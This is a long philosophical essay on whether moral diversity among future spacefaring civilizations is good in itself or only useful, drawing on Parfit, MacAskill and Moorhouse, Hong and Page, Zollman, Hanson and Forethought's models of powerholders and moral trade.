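| Proposal | Someone who values diversity | Someone who values existing things, as Cohen does |
|---|---|---|
| Settle empty systems with ten ways of life instead of one | In favour | No reason either way |
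| Merge ten existing civilizations into one | Against | Against |
| Divide one existing civilization into ten different ones | In favour | Against |
| Replace one of ten with a new one that is equally different | Indifferent | Against |

A believer in diversity ranks Federated above Unified whichever came first, but for Cohen's conservative it matters which one already exists. She would resist merging Federated's peoples if it existed, but she would also resist breaking up Unified if it had existed for a million years and was worth having.

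The founders cannot choose between Unified and Federated just by predicting what their descendants will want. Maier argues that people's values depend on the conditions they grow up in, so future generations who grow up with little biodiversity will not miss it. Morrow replies that the same reasoning could support any conclusion, since people who grow up with a lot of biodiversity will value that. Similarly, the citizens of Unified might cherish their one civilization and the citizens of Federated their ten.

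## The view that moral diversity is distributed error

If some values are correct, a society that holds others devotes its laws, schools and wealth to the wrong ends, however sincere its members are and however much people cherish it. Someone who believes this sees moral diversity as error distributed over many places. She may compare ten value systems to ten treatments for one infection, only one of which works well. She may see a point in trying all ten while nobody knows which one that is, but she will not think the patients are better off because some of them get the wrong drug.

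Even a disagreement that looks small could lead to a large loss of value. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, assumes that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. It describes two people who both come to accept classical utilitarianism, and so want as much happiness in the world as possible. They could still disagree about what happiness is, which experiences are best, and what sizes and types of brain produce them most efficiently. If each ran half of settled space, each might think the other's half was mostly wasted.

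Today, people with very different outlooks agree that health, wealth and autonomy are good. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this agreement to weaken, because these goods are useful for almost any aim, and people who have plenty of them will turn to the aims themselves. A society devoted to pleasure might move towards an undifferentiated bliss in which its members have few preferences left, which a society devoted to satisfying preferences would regard as a loss.

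### Monism, realism and convergence

Someone who sees moral diversity as error may also believe that there is only one basic good, that morality is objective, and that everyone would agree about it after enough reflection. These beliefs are independent of one another. The first, value monism, concerns how many basic goods there are. The second is moral realism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* defines as the thesis that there are moral truths independent of human practices and thinking. The third is a prediction about what people would believe if they reflected under good conditions.

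A realist may be a pluralist who holds that justice and mercy are both objectively good and that neither reduces to the other. Someone who rejects realism may still be a monist, caring only about pleasure and regarding this as her own preference. People could also converge even if there were no moral truth to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the Mormon Church, which endorsed polygamy until the United States government pressured it intensely. In 1890 the church's president announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

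*An Alternative to Relativism* uses the name "convergentism" for a common-sense picture of morality in which moral beliefs can be true or false, their truth is not relative, and everyone would agree on what is true under ideal conditions. The essay raises the possibility that thoughtful people would never agree about some questions, such as whether it is wrong to eat animals that die instantly and painlessly. Someone who accepted this could stop predicting agreement and still believe that one answer is true.

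Calling moral diversity error requires believing only that a civilization's values can be mistaken and that some differences between civilizations are such mistakes. It doesn't require monism, because a pluralist can also think that a civilization has overlooked a basic good or admires something bad. Realism supplies the most natural sense in which values could be mistaken, but a realist need not regard every difference as an error. Enoch points out in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism* that realists claim only that some moral truths are objective. A realist could think it objectively true that cruelty is wrong, but that no objective truth settles whether a society should prefer contemplation to commerce.

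Derek Parfit believed in moral truth and hoped for convergence on it. In *Responses* (2017), he stood by his earlier remark that it would be "a tragedy" if there were no single true morality, and by his claim that conflicting moralities cannot all be true. The seminar notes *(outline for presentation, Nov. 5)* (2013) set out his Convergence Claim, which is that people would have similar normative beliefs if they shared the same normative concepts, knew all the relevant non-normative facts, had thought carefully about the arguments, and were under no distorting influence. According to the notes, this is an empirical claim, and "distorting" has to refer to how people form their beliefs, because the claim would be trivial if the word meant whatever leads people away from the truth.

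The condition about distortion is hard to apply to civilizations. A society of warriors and a society of monks both shape the beliefs of children who grow up in them. To call only one of these upbringings distorting, we would need a standard that did not depend on assuming whose values were right.

### Ten value systems, one of them right

An invented example shows how much value might be lost to moral error. Ten civilizations with different values each hold a tenth of settled space. One has the correct values and achieves everything of value that is possible in its share, which is 10 per cent of the total. The other nine each achieve a fifth of what is possible in theirs, which adds 2 per cent each. Together they achieve 28 per cent of all possible value, whereas a future unified under the correct values would achieve all of it.

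But unification improves the expected result only if whoever chooses the values does better than chance. If one system is picked at random and takes over everything, there is a one in ten chance of achieving 100 per cent and a nine in ten chance of achieving 20 per cent, so the expected result is again 28 per cent.

| Future | Chance that the correct values prevail everywhere | Possible results | Expected result |
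|---|---|---|---|
| Ten systems with equal shares | None | 28% | 28% |
| One system, picked at random | 10% | 100% or 20% | 28% |
| One system, picked well | 50% | 100% or 20% | 60% |
| One system, picked badly | 5% | 100% or 20% | 24% |

The choice might be better than chance if people made it after long and honest inquiry, but it might be worse if war decided it and the societies with the best values were the least willing to fight.

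Someone unsure which values are correct needs a further reason, such as an aversion to risk, to hedge by keeping all ten. If she cares only about expected value, she is indifferent in the example between a certain 28 per cent and a gamble worth 28 per cent on average. Suppose instead that she scores each result by its square root, so that each additional gain counts for less. The plural future then scores √0.28, or about 0.53, and the gamble scores 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × √0.2, or about 0.50. She would choose the plural future even if it achieved only 26 per cent.

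A different attitude to risk favours the gamble. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask how likely a "mostly-great" future is, one that achieves most of the possible value. In the example, the gamble has a 10 per cent chance of producing a mostly-great future, while the plural future is certain not to be one.

Learning could also justify hedging. Parfit accepted the claim, which he called important and Millian, that people may get closer to the truth by trying to resolve conflicts between their theories. If the nine civilizations adopted the correct values after a tenth of the available time, the plural future would achieve about 93 per cent. They would first have to recognize those values as better, and adopting them would end their moral diversity. If they never learned, they might still gain by trading things they cared little about for things they cared about more. These are reasons to think diversity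 is useful, but they don't show that it is good in itself.

Someone who values moral diversity for its own sake will object that the example assumes one value system could achieve everything that matters. If moral diversity itself matters, no single system can do that, and the best unified future falls short of 100 per cent. But for the plural future to be as good as one unified under otherwise correct values, diversity would have to make up 72 percentage points.

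Baum and Owe test how much weight diversity deserves by imagining a genie that will arrange the cosmos in whatever way is morally best. One of them would tell the genie to maximize other intrinsic values and use diversity only to break ties. The other would give up some of those values for more diversity, but not much. Neither view could justify giving up 72 points. But even using diversity only as a tie-breaker gives some reason to prefer the ten systems to one picked at random, because the two options have the same expected result.

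### Whether reflection would lead to agreement

If reflection reliably led people to the correct values, a unified future would do much better than chance. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that a surprising number of readers of their drafts thought even a global dictator would have a good chance of success. These readers believed that, under the right conditions, the dictator would work out what makes the future valuable, come to want it, and mostly bring it about. But MacAskill and Moorhouse think it unlikely that most people with power would both converge on an accurate view and be motivated to act on it.

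On one view, moral reflection is partly a random walk. Two people who leave the same spot and walk ten metres in any direction are still close together, but after a hundred miles they may be very far apart. People have done little moral reflection so far, so their present agreement is weak evidence that they would still agree after much more reflection.

If moral realism is true, good arguments may lead people towards the same beliefs. But the correct view may strike most of them as alien, and they may decline to act on it or even to learn it. If realism is false, the outcome depends on where people start and how they choose to reflect, including how much weight they give to first intuitions and how far they are willing to move from their present preferences. MacAskill and Moorhouse think shared human preferences are far too weak to bring about detailed agreement, which they compare to two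 people picking the same needle out of an astronomical haystack.

They therefore doubt the common idea that human beings would converge with one another while aliens and AI systems would not. They think it more likely that either almost nobody would converge or something about the world would draw many kinds of beings to the same values. If something does, ten civilizations that remain free to reflect may correct their errors without anyone imposing unity. If nothing does, an authority that imposes unity is unlikely to find the correct values, if there are any. Anyone who argues that civilizations should be unified because they make moral errors has to explain why the unifier would see what the others had missed.

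Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, ask how AI systems should behave among people who disagree. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, they decline to assume that rational people would eventually agree on one ethics under ideal conditions. They call this assumption the "Axiom of Rational Convergence" and compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which geometers can replace with a different axiom to get another consistent geometry. Similarly, they try to build an account of social life in which disagreement lasts indefinitely.

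Leibo and colleagues use "mistake theory" to name the view that people disagree because some of them lack information or reason badly. They favour "conflict theory", which holds that people often disagree because their interests and ways of life differ. One society may think a division is fair if everyone gets the same, while others go by need, effort or rank, and each answer supports a different kind of economy. They compare progress to sewing together a large quilt of many colours, an image they take from the philosopher Richard Rorty. Courts, legislatures and habits of compromise are the stitches, and they can hold people together even if those people never agree about values.

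As evidence, Leibo and colleagues cite disagreements that persist even when people have more education, information and time to think. Canal-U's lecture summary *The Persistence of Moral Disagreement* reports that recent studies of different cultural groups suggest that even rational, impartial and fully informed people would still disagree. Some realists answer that people who disagree today have not yet used the right method, which is to adjust their principles and their judgements about cases until the two fit together. *The Argument From Moral Disagreement* replies that this method probably would not produce agreement either. All of this evidence is indirect, because nobody has studied people in ideal conditions.

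Even permanent disagreement would not show that nobody is mistaken. A monist could accept the coexistence of different moral views as the best arrangement for people who will never agree, and still think most of those views are wrong. Leibo and colleagues reply that the single true view may be a product of philosophy that no one could ever find, and that attempts to put such a view into practice risk becoming coercive. That is a good reason not to force agreement on anyone, but not a reason to regret agreement that people reach peacefully.

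### Differences that are not errors

A monist can welcome much variety. If happiness is the only basic good, a world of monasteries and a world of trading ports may both have the right way of life, because different people are happy in each. But if people found the design that gives the most welfare, a monist might want to tile the universe with it, as Baum and Owe put it. And even while she welcomes many ways of life, she never has a reason, as a monist, to want other civilizations to reject her values.

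Realists can go further and accept that several value systems are equally free of error. They can agree with Schwitzgebel that many dilemmas have no decisively best answer. Parfit thought that comparisons of value are often imprecise, and the comparison between the monastery world and the trading world seems to be. He also pointed out that "not worse than" is not transitive. A trading world may be no worse than a monastery world, and a slightly inferior monastery world may be no worse than the trading world, but the inferior monastery world is still worse than the original one. A civilization could therefore revise its values repeatedly, each time adopting values no worse than the ones it gave up, and still end up worse than it began.

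One reader of Schwitzgebel's essay asked about dilemmas that may have a right answer. In a typical trolley problem, someone can pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. The reader doubted that it would be better for some people to pull the lever and others not to, because one group might be acting wrongly, and moral correctness should take priority over diversity. The reader instead hoped for many paths to happiness within moral limits.

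Schwitzgebel thinks nobody can separate ethics from the rest of life in this way. A philosophy professor, a civil rights lawyer, an athlete and a farmer value different things, and he sees no point in sorting their values into those that may vary and those that may not. But a lawyer and a farmer can have different priorities and still agree that law and farming are both worth doing. They can even agree on what makes both worth doing, which is the kind of agreement a monist hopes for.

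### Diversity as a preference

If there are no moral truths independent of what people think, no civilization's values can be false in the way a realist supposes, but that does not make diversity good. On the simplest kind of subjectivism, one outcome is better than another if and only if you prefer it. A person who wants only happiness will still judge, by her own standard, that nine civilizations with other aims are wasting their resources. Someone else may value moral diversity among civilizations for its own sake, without having to show that her preference corresponds to a fact about the universe.

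The philosopher Walter Veit has criticized Schwitzgebel from an anti-realist position. According to readers who commented on his reply, he objects that people's shared liking for diversity does not show that it has value apart from anyone who values it. One of them also says he argues that anyone who really cares about diversity should avoid doctrines that prescribe a single true structure of values. An anti-realist can take this advice more easily than a realist can, but she cannot tell someone who prefers uniformity that he has overlooked a truth. She can only describe what attracts her to a varied world and see whether it attracts him too.

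### Cruel civilizations

Suppose that one of the nine mistaken civilizations in the earlier example is cruel, and makes its tenth of settled space as bad as the best civilization's tenth is good. The plural future now achieves 10 + 16 − 10, or 16 per cent. Choosing one system at random has the same expected result but different risks. The plural future is certain to contain a horrible region, while the unified one has a 10 per cent chance of being horrible everywhere. If the other nine civilizations divided the cruel one's share equally, the plural future would achieve about 29 per cent.

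Defenders of moral diversity usually exclude such a civilization. Schwitzgebel reports Olivia Bailey and Thi Nguyen's defence of moral diversity with the proviso "Nazis not welcome". He also hopes that the inhabitants of a distant planet would fight and disagree, though "not genocidally". Leibo and colleagues accept the condemnation of extreme acts such as war crimes. These exceptions are arbitrary if they only reflect the limits of the writers' sympathies.

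Leibo and colleagues regard such condemnations as rules that particular political systems use to protect pluralism and keep coexistence from breaking down, rather than as timeless truths. Anyone who values diversity can accept this as a reason to oppose a civilization that exterminates its neighbours. It is less clear what this view implies about a civilization that tortures its own members and leaves everyone else alone.

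Another principle is that variety adds value only among good things. Baum and Owe suggest where the line could be: something has negative intrinsic value if it would be better for it not to exist, as with a life of nothing but excruciating pain. They tentatively think that if three people in such pain had to survive the end of the universe, it would be better for all three to suffer the same kind. The Saturation View has a similar implication, because it treats more of a familiar kind of suffering as less bad than a new kind. But Forethought concedes that the theory's implications in some very negative worlds are "hard to stomach".

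Bad people can differ in ways unrelated to what makes them bad. Patrick Shin found it absurd to care about the racial diversity of a gang of violent bank robbers. Baum and Owe disagree, and say that if only bank robbers could survive, it would be better for them to be racially diverse. By the same reasoning, two cruel civilizations might be better for having different music, but not for having different methods of torture.

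The line between good and bad is not arbitrary. Defenders of diversity can use it to welcome civilizations that are far from the best and reject those that are worse than nothing. But they must also admit that some ends are bad whoever pursues them. Someone who sees moral diversity as error can then ask why a civilization just above the line should get credit for its mistakes. The best answer is that it gets credit for any good things that no other civilization has, and none for its mistakes. Anyone who gives this answer values a variety of goods, and values differences in moral belief only as a means to that variety.

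Many civilizations would have both good and bad features. One might put up magnificent buildings with forced labour. We can admire the buildings and condemn the labour, but if the civilization could not have built them any other way, we have to decide whether the world is better with both or with neither.

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe the possibility that people will learn to design digital minds that never complain and genuinely enjoy a kind of servitude that might still be bad. Neither principle clearly excludes this. A civilization built on the work of such minds could live at peace with its neighbours and contain very little suffering. It would be a triumph under some value systems and a catastrophe under others. People who favour diversity have to rely on some of the disputed values to decide whether it belongs in a good plural future.

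### Views on which diversity is worthless

Baum and Owe point out that moral views include views about intrinsic value. A wide enough range of value systems would therefore include some on which diversity is worthless, and anyone who values the whole range has a reason to be glad that these exist too. This is odd but not contradictory. A historian of religion can be glad that there are faiths she does not share. Schwitzgebel closes his essay by telling readers who disagree, "Good!" If every civilization valued diversity, one that did not would make the whole more varied.

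A civilization whose members think every other value system is an error has a reason to convert its neighbours. If it converts them all, moral diversity disappears. If the neighbours stop it, its members can keep their belief but cannot fully live by it. Someone who values moral diversity can therefore want such a civilization to exist only as long as it fails at what matters most to its members.

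Someone who argues that moral diversity is good for its own sake brings the world a little closer to agreement about what is good each time she persuades another person. To be consistent, she should hope that some people never believe her. Few other moral convictions have this consequence. Someone who thinks cruelty is wrong, for example, has no reason to want a few people to go on thinking it is fine.

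## Diversity as insurance and as a means of discovery

Someone who thinks that nine of ten value systems are mistaken can still want all ten to survive for now. She may not know which one is correct, and if only one civilization existed, its collapse would leave none. On this view, diversity matters only for its effects. Its defenders have to show that diversity produces those effects and that no easier method would work as well.

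### Insurance

Suppose a civilization has a 20 per cent chance of collapsing over some long period. If humanity has only one civilization, it has a 20 per cent chance of losing everything. If it has five and their risks are independent, so that one collapse doesn't make another more likely, the chance that all five collapse is 0.2 to the fifth power, which is 0.00032, or about 1 in 3,000.

If there is also a 5 per cent chance of a shock that would destroy all five at once, such as a war among them or a disease that spreads along their trade routes, the chance of losing everything rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.00032, or about 5 per cent. Founding more civilizations would hardly help, because the same shock would destroy them too.

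| Arrangement | Chance of losing everything |
|---|---|
| One civilization | 20% |
| Five with independent risks | 0.032% |
| Five with independent risks and a 5% shared shock | 5.03% |
| Five that all stand or fall together | 20% |

Independence protects the five civilizations, and they can differ greatly without having it. If they have different religions, laws and music but all buy their food from one planet, a crop failure there could starve them all. Five identical civilizations that each grow their own food would be safer from that danger. Difference helps when the danger lies in the way of life itself. If a constitution has a flaw that is bound to bring down any society that adopts it, five societies that share that constitution will all collapse, but five with different constitutions probably won't all collapse.

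Even then, the useful differences may have little to do with values, since civilizations with the same values can still have different constitutions, crops and defences. They would need different values only if some values were themselves dangerous, for example if a people prized courage so much that it never backed down from a war.

Having five civilizations also makes it more likely that at least one will collapse. In the example without a shared shock, that chance is 67 per cent, and on average one of the five collapses. If nobody resettles the ruins, the expected loss is a fifth of civilization, the same as for a single civilization with a 20 per cent risk. The insurance is worth having if the survivors can rebuild, or if losing everything is more than five times as bad as losing a fifth. Many people would say it is, because a total loss would leave nobody to have descendants.

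### Discovery

Mill's experiments in living suggest that diversity also helps people find out what is worth copying. If each of ten civilizations has an independent 10 per cent chance of reaching some moral insight, such as that slavery is wrong, the chance that at least one reaches it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* reports an argument of this kind by Olivia Bailey and Thi Nguyen, who expect most unusual moral visions to be mistaken but think a few may turn out to be real advances, as those of the first abolitionists did.

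The other civilizations benefit only if they recognize the insight and adopt it. If they never do, each has only its own 10 per cent chance of reaching it, so on average 10 per cent of civilizations have the insight. If they always do, the average rises to 65 per cent. If each has an even chance of adopting an insight that another has reached, the average is about 38 per cent.

Discovery therefore requires contact, which can weaken diversity's value as insurance. Ships that bring news of a better law can also bring a plague or an army. Contact also tends to make people think alike, and ten civilizations with the same schools and scriptures would probably overlook the same things.

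Moral insights are harder to recognize than good medicines. Slaveholders who hear that a distant people has abolished slavery may see abolition as just another foreign error. And if a persuasive mistake is as likely to arise as an insight, and spreads as easily, the ten connected civilizations have the same 65 per cent chance of ending up with the mistake. For diversity to help, people must be better than chance at telling insights from mistakes. If they are, even a neighbour's failed experiment can serve as a warning.

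### Diversity against ability

The best-known mathematical argument that diversity is useful comes from Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. They asked whether a team of the best individual problem solvers could do worse than a team picked at random from the same pool.

In their simulation, 2,000 points lie on a circle, and each has a random value between 0 and 100. A problem solver is a short program with three step lengths, such as 1, 4 and 11. It checks the points that many places ahead, moves whenever it finds a higher value, and stops when none of its steps leads to one. Team members take turns, each starting where the last one stopped, until none can find a higher value.

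With steps of up to 20 places, there are 6,840 possible problem solvers. Over 50 trials, a team of the ten best reached an average value of 93.52, while a team of ten chosen at random reached 96.08. The best problem solvers tended to have similar steps, so they got stuck at the same points. When a member of the random team got stuck, another was more likely to find a way forward. Choosing at random also sacrificed little individual ability. In a typical run with steps of up to 12 places, the best problem solver in the pool averaged 87.3 working alone, and the worst 84.3.

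Hong and Page added a theorem. They assumed that no problem solver always finds the best solution, that wherever one gets stuck short of it, another can make progress, and that one problem solver is better than all the rest. From this they concluded that, for some group sizes, a randomly drawn group will outperform an equal number of the best individuals from a larger random draw. They summed up their results as "diversity trumps ability".

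In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that the theorem is false as stated and trivial once corrected. She illustrated the proof with six problem solvers, one for each face of a die. Fifty rolls will almost certainly produce a group that includes all six, who between them can always find the best point. Keeping the fifty best from 10,000 rolls will almost certainly produce fifty copies of the single best problem solver. Hong and Page assumed that extra copies add nothing, so this second group fails whenever its one member would have failed alone. Unsurprisingly, the best problem solver does better with five different helpers than with copies of itself. Thompson pointed out that an employer cannot hire fifty copies of the best applicant.

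She reproduced the result of the simulation but disputed the explanation. If diversity made the random teams successful, more diverse teams should have done even better. But the teams she built to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's own measure did worse than the median of 200 random teams. She attributed the random teams' success to randomness, which programmers have long used to improve searches. A later paper, *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models give no reliable evidence of when it does. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) removes the clones, changes other assumptions, and derives a theorem in which ability beats diversity.

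Clones are less far-fetched among civilizations than among job applicants, since Unified could consist of a hundred near copies of one society, which might all get stuck on the same problems. But Thompson also remarks that ten copies of a program would paint the same wall of a house ten times, while ten people would divide up the work. The people of Unified could also divide up their work, by assigning different lines of inquiry to different star systems.

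The simulation also provides little evidence about diversity of values, because every problem solver in it has the same goal. They differ in how they search, but they all rank 96 above 93. At most, the result is a reason for people with common aims to try different methods.

### Disagreement that should end

The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied how long a group investigating a question should keep disagreeing. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) explains his models with doctors who choose between two drugs. The old drug works half the time and the new one works 50.1 per cent of the time, but the doctors don't know which is better. Each doctor prescribes the drug she thinks is better, sees how her patients and her contacts' patients do, and revises her opinion.

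If the new drug's early results happen to be poor and every doctor hears about them, they may all give it up, and nobody then collects the evidence that would change their minds. If each doctor hears from only two colleagues, the bad news spreads slowly, and a few are likely to keep prescribing the drug until better results come in. Zollman found that groups with fewer connections took longer to agree but were more likely to agree on the better drug.

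His historical example was the stomach ulcer. In 1954 a study of biopsies from more than a thousand patients found no bacteria living in the stomach, partly because the researcher used a stain that showed them poorly. Most scientists then gave up the theory that bacteria cause ulcers. Robin Warren saw the bacteria in 1979, and in 2005 he and Barry Marshall won a Nobel Prize for showing that these bacteria are the main cause of ulcers. If more scientists had missed the 1954 study or refused to believe it, somebody might have found the cause earlier.

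Stubbornness, like isolation, can preserve disagreement. But when Zollman's inquirers were both stubborn and poorly connected, many groups still disagreed after 10,000 rounds. He concluded that inquirers need "transient diversity", which lasts long enough for them to test each option properly and then ends in agreement.

Rosenstock and colleagues reran the models with a wider range of parameter values and found that isolation helps only when learning is hard. With six doctors each treating 1,000 patients per round, the less connected group had an advantage of about two percentage points when the new drug worked 51 per cent of the time. At 53 per cent the advantage had practically vanished, and isolation only slowed the doctors down. They think telling real researchers to communicate less is poor advice, but accept that temporary diversity is useful, because that result holds in many different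 models.

Smaldino, Moser and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, reviewed six families of models and some experiments. They argue that prolonging diversity tends to improve the answer a group finally settles on, but also delays it. In one experiment, players combined ingredients into potions against a virus, and could use successful potions as ingredients in later ones. Players divided into small groups with occasional contact did better than players who could all see one another's results. The divided groups resemble a future of separate civilizations that trade ideas from time to time.

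The delay can do serious harm. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* (2023) warns that the mechanisms that create diversity can also keep scientists from agreeing promptly on a successful theory. If one civilization learns that a common practice is cruel, the victims in neighbouring civilizations continue to suffer while their rulers remain unconvinced.

Civilizations may well find it hard to learn about morality, since there are few of them and the results of an experiment could take centuries to appear. That favours keeping some distance between them. But Smaldino and colleagues found exceptions, mainly for simple problems and for teams whose members had conflicting incentives. The models they reviewed assume that inquirers share goals and agree about how good any solution is, and civilizations with different values may lack that agreement. If a civilization devoted to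 pleasure and one devoted to piety both watch a third abolish its temples and become happier, they can agree about every fact and still disagree about whether the experiment worked.

### Europe's rival states

David Hume thought history showed the benefits of political division. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Hume on the Rise And Progress of the Arts And Sciences* (2022), he says that small states favour learning because they limit authority as well as power. When neighbouring states have frequent contact through trade and the arts, their "mutual jealousy" keeps them from accepting one another's judgements too easily.

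Some historians explain the economic rise of Western Europe in a similar way. *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues, 2023) summarizes two such explanations. Joel Mokyr argues that Europe's political division created a competitive market for ideas, which helped make the Industrial Revolution possible. Walter Scheidel argues that division kept rulers from shutting down innovation, and that military competition led states to improve their institutions. A centralized empire like China's could suppress unwelcome ideas more easily.

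Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues investigated why Europe was divided. They covered a map of the world with 65,641 hexagons, each about two days' walk across, and made each one an independent state in 1000 BCE. They then simulated 2,500 years of war and secession in five-year steps. Fighting was more likely in fertile hexagons, states with more resources were more likely to win, and mountains and extreme temperatures made conquest harder.

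They ran the simulation 30 times and measured unification with an index that equals 1 when one state holds a whole region and 0.2 when five equal states share it. China's index passed 0.5 after about 1,500 years and came close to 1 by the end, while Europe's was still about 0.2. When they removed only the obstacles or only the differences in fertility, China still unified first. When they removed both, the two regions unified at about the same pace.

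Philip Hoffman criticizes the geographical explanation, pointing out that China is more mountainous than Europe. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues answer that the position of the mountains matters more than their extent, because Europe's mountains separate several fertile regions while China's leave a large central plain open. Victoria Hui denies that China was destined for unity and thinks that Europe's division was largely due to chance.

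This dispute is about what divided Europe, and the simulation doesn't model invention, so it cannot show that division caused innovation. It does make it less likely that Europe stayed divided because its people were inventive. But geography could have helped Europe in other ways, such as by giving it a long coastline for trade. Division is also not enough by itself. China was divided for long periods, and Southeast Asia had many tiny, fragile states, but neither had an industrial revolution of its own. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues suggest that the medium size of Europe's states mattered.

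Even if the historians are right, their argument supports having several centres of power, not several value systems. Europe's rulers were mostly Christian, and their scholars wrote to each other in Latin. A writer silenced by one prince needed another who would let him publish, and the second prince could have shared the first's values. The princes also spent much of their subjects' wealth on fighting one another, and many of those subjects died in the wars.

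### Hanson on cultural drift

The economist Robin Hanson has recently argued that cultures, much like species, need variety to stay healthy. A change in customs can spread because it is fashionable, even if it does harm. When there are many small, separate cultures, those with harmful customs tend to shrink, collapse or copy their more successful neighbours. If they merge into a few large cultures that rarely fail, this selection weakens and harmful changes can accumulate. Hanson calls this process cultural drift and thinks it is leading the modern world into maladaptive customs, which make a culture less able to sustain itself.

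For example, if couples in one of a hundred cultures came to have only one child on average, that culture would halve with each generation while the others continued as before. If everyone belonged to a single culture, the same change would shrink all of humanity, and there would be no other culture to show that people could live differently.

Hanson has predicted that selection will eventually favour cultures that tolerate new cultures breaking away from them. One commenter on his blog, Overcoming Bias, objected that a culture does not gain members by creating rivals, so selection should favour cultures that keep their members. Another doubted that modern states would ever let cultures differ in the customs that matter most, as they once widely did over slavery and ritual killing. A third pointed out that more variety would not be enough if selection remained weak, because harmful customs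 would still survive.

A culture can also be good at surviving but bad to live in. One commenter gives the example of a culture that restricts free speech. It may keep more of its members, because they never hear the heresies that would tempt them away, but it loses the innovations that free speech would have brought. It might even drive out freer cultures before those innovations appeared. Someone who accepts all of Hanson's reasoning about selection therefore still needs a separate argument that the cultures selection favours are good.

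Hanson's selection mechanism also requires some civilizations to collapse, lose their members or give up their customs, while a person who wants many civilizations as insurance hopes that none will collapse. These losses can be peaceful, since people can move away or imitate their neighbours. But if all the less successful civilizations imitate the same neighbour, they will end up with the monoculture that Hanson fears.

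### When the benefits run out

If diversity matters only for its effects, it becomes less valuable as people learn more and face fewer dangers. Suppose a moral insight is worth 100 units and keeping ten societies different sacrifices 20 units. Ten societies have a 65 per cent chance of finding the insight and one society has a 10 per cent chance, so if the others always adopt an insight that one society finds, diversity brings an expected gain of 55 units. If, after long inquiry, people think there is only a 30 per cent chance that anything remains to be found, the expected gain falls to about 17 units, which is less than the 20 units sacrificed. Diversity also becomes less valuable as insurance when dangers recede. If the risk that a single civilization will collapse falls from 20 per cent to 0.1 per cent, adding four more can reduce the risk by at most 0.1 percentage points.

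People may believe they have finished learning when they haven't. The scientists who gave up the bacterial theory of ulcers, for example, thought they had good evidence. Since a way of life is hard to recreate once it has disappeared, someone who values diversity only as a means should preserve it for longer than her present estimate of its benefits would justify. But this reason for caution also weakens as the chance of error shrinks.

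She should also accept any substitute that works as well and takes fewer resources. A library of laws, languages and rituals might preserve what a civilization has learned with far fewer resources than keeping the civilization going. The library would work as insurance only if it survived the disaster and someone was left to use it. It would be less useful for discovery than a living civilization, whose people can respond to questions the library's records don't answer. Many customs also depend on skills that nobody writes down, so readers might not be able to revive them.

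Simulations might fill some of these gaps by showing how a society would respond to problems it has never faced. A rough simulation could test a tax law or a system of defence. But to learn whether a way of life is good for the people who live it, researchers might have to simulate them in enough detail that they have experiences of their own. The simulation would then contain a living society, whose members could suffer if the experiment went badly.

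## How many holders of power would serve a good future

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* tries to estimate how many different value systems a society needs. It counts powerholders, the people who jointly decide how the future goes, and concludes that roughly 10,000 to a million of them would give the best chance of a near-best future, assuming any two differ as much as two living people picked at random. Forethought mainly worries that advanced AI could let a small group seize power, but its models apply to any society about to divide up a vast amount of space.

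### Rare altruists and their rivals

One model, which Forethought credits to MacAskill, has three kinds of powerholder. Bodhisattvas, named after Buddhist figures who devote themselves to helping others, hold the correct values and want to fill as much of the universe as possible with varied, flourishing beings. Rivals want just as much of the universe for something incompatible with that, such as copies of themselves or untouched galaxies. Easygoers, who are much more common, want a pleasant human society in the Milky Way and care little about anything beyond it.

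Suppose these people bid for space at an auction. Easygoers drive up prices nearby, so bodhisattvas and rivals divide the cheap, distant galaxies between them. If both groups are equally rich on average, the future achieves this share of all possible value:

B/(R + B)

B is the number of bodhisattvas and R is the number of rivals. A small group of powerholders will probably include neither, and each additional person is another chance of including a bodhisattva.

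Once at least one bodhisattva or rival holds power, adding people no longer raises the expected value. Suppose the two kinds are equally common. If exactly one such person holds power, the future has an even chance of achieving everything or nothing, which averages 50 per cent. With two, there is a quarter chance of achieving everything, a half chance of achieving half and a quarter chance of achieving nothing, which also averages 50 per cent. With hundreds, the result will almost certainly be close to 50 per cent. Adding people lowers the variance but leaves the average at p/(p + q), where p is the rate of bodhisattvas and q the rate of rivals.

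For N powerholders picked independently, the expected value is therefore

p/(p + q) × [1 − (1 − p − q)ᴺ]

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one powerholder is a bodhisattva or a rival. If bodhisattvas and rivals each make up 1 in 10,000 people, 100 powerholders achieve about 1 per cent of possible value on average, 10,000 achieve 43 per cent and 100,000 achieve almost exactly 50 per cent.

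Nobody knows how common bodhisattvas are, so Forethought multiplies three guesses: that 0.1 to 50 per cent of people are committed enough to doing good, that 10 to 50 per cent of those would reflect in the right way, and that 1 to 100 per cent of those start from the right intuitions. The result is between one in a million and one in four. Because this range is so wide, each tenfold increase in the number of powerholders adds a similar amount of expected value, until the gains level off somewhere between 100,000 and a million.

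### Moral trade

A bodhisattva can do well at the auction because most other bidders don't want what she wants. Ord (2015), in *Moral Trade*, studies exchanges of this kind, which are made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In his main example, Victoria, a vegetarian, wants to reduce animal suffering, while Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty but thinks animals don't matter morally. They agree that he will stop eating meat if she gives 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty. Neither would have changed without the agreement, but each thinks it makes the world better for a small personal sacrifice.

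People who want opposite things can also trade. Ord imagines two colleagues who are about to give $1,000 each, one to a campaign for gun control and the other to a campaign against it. Since their gifts would largely cancel out, both prefer to send the money to Oxfam.

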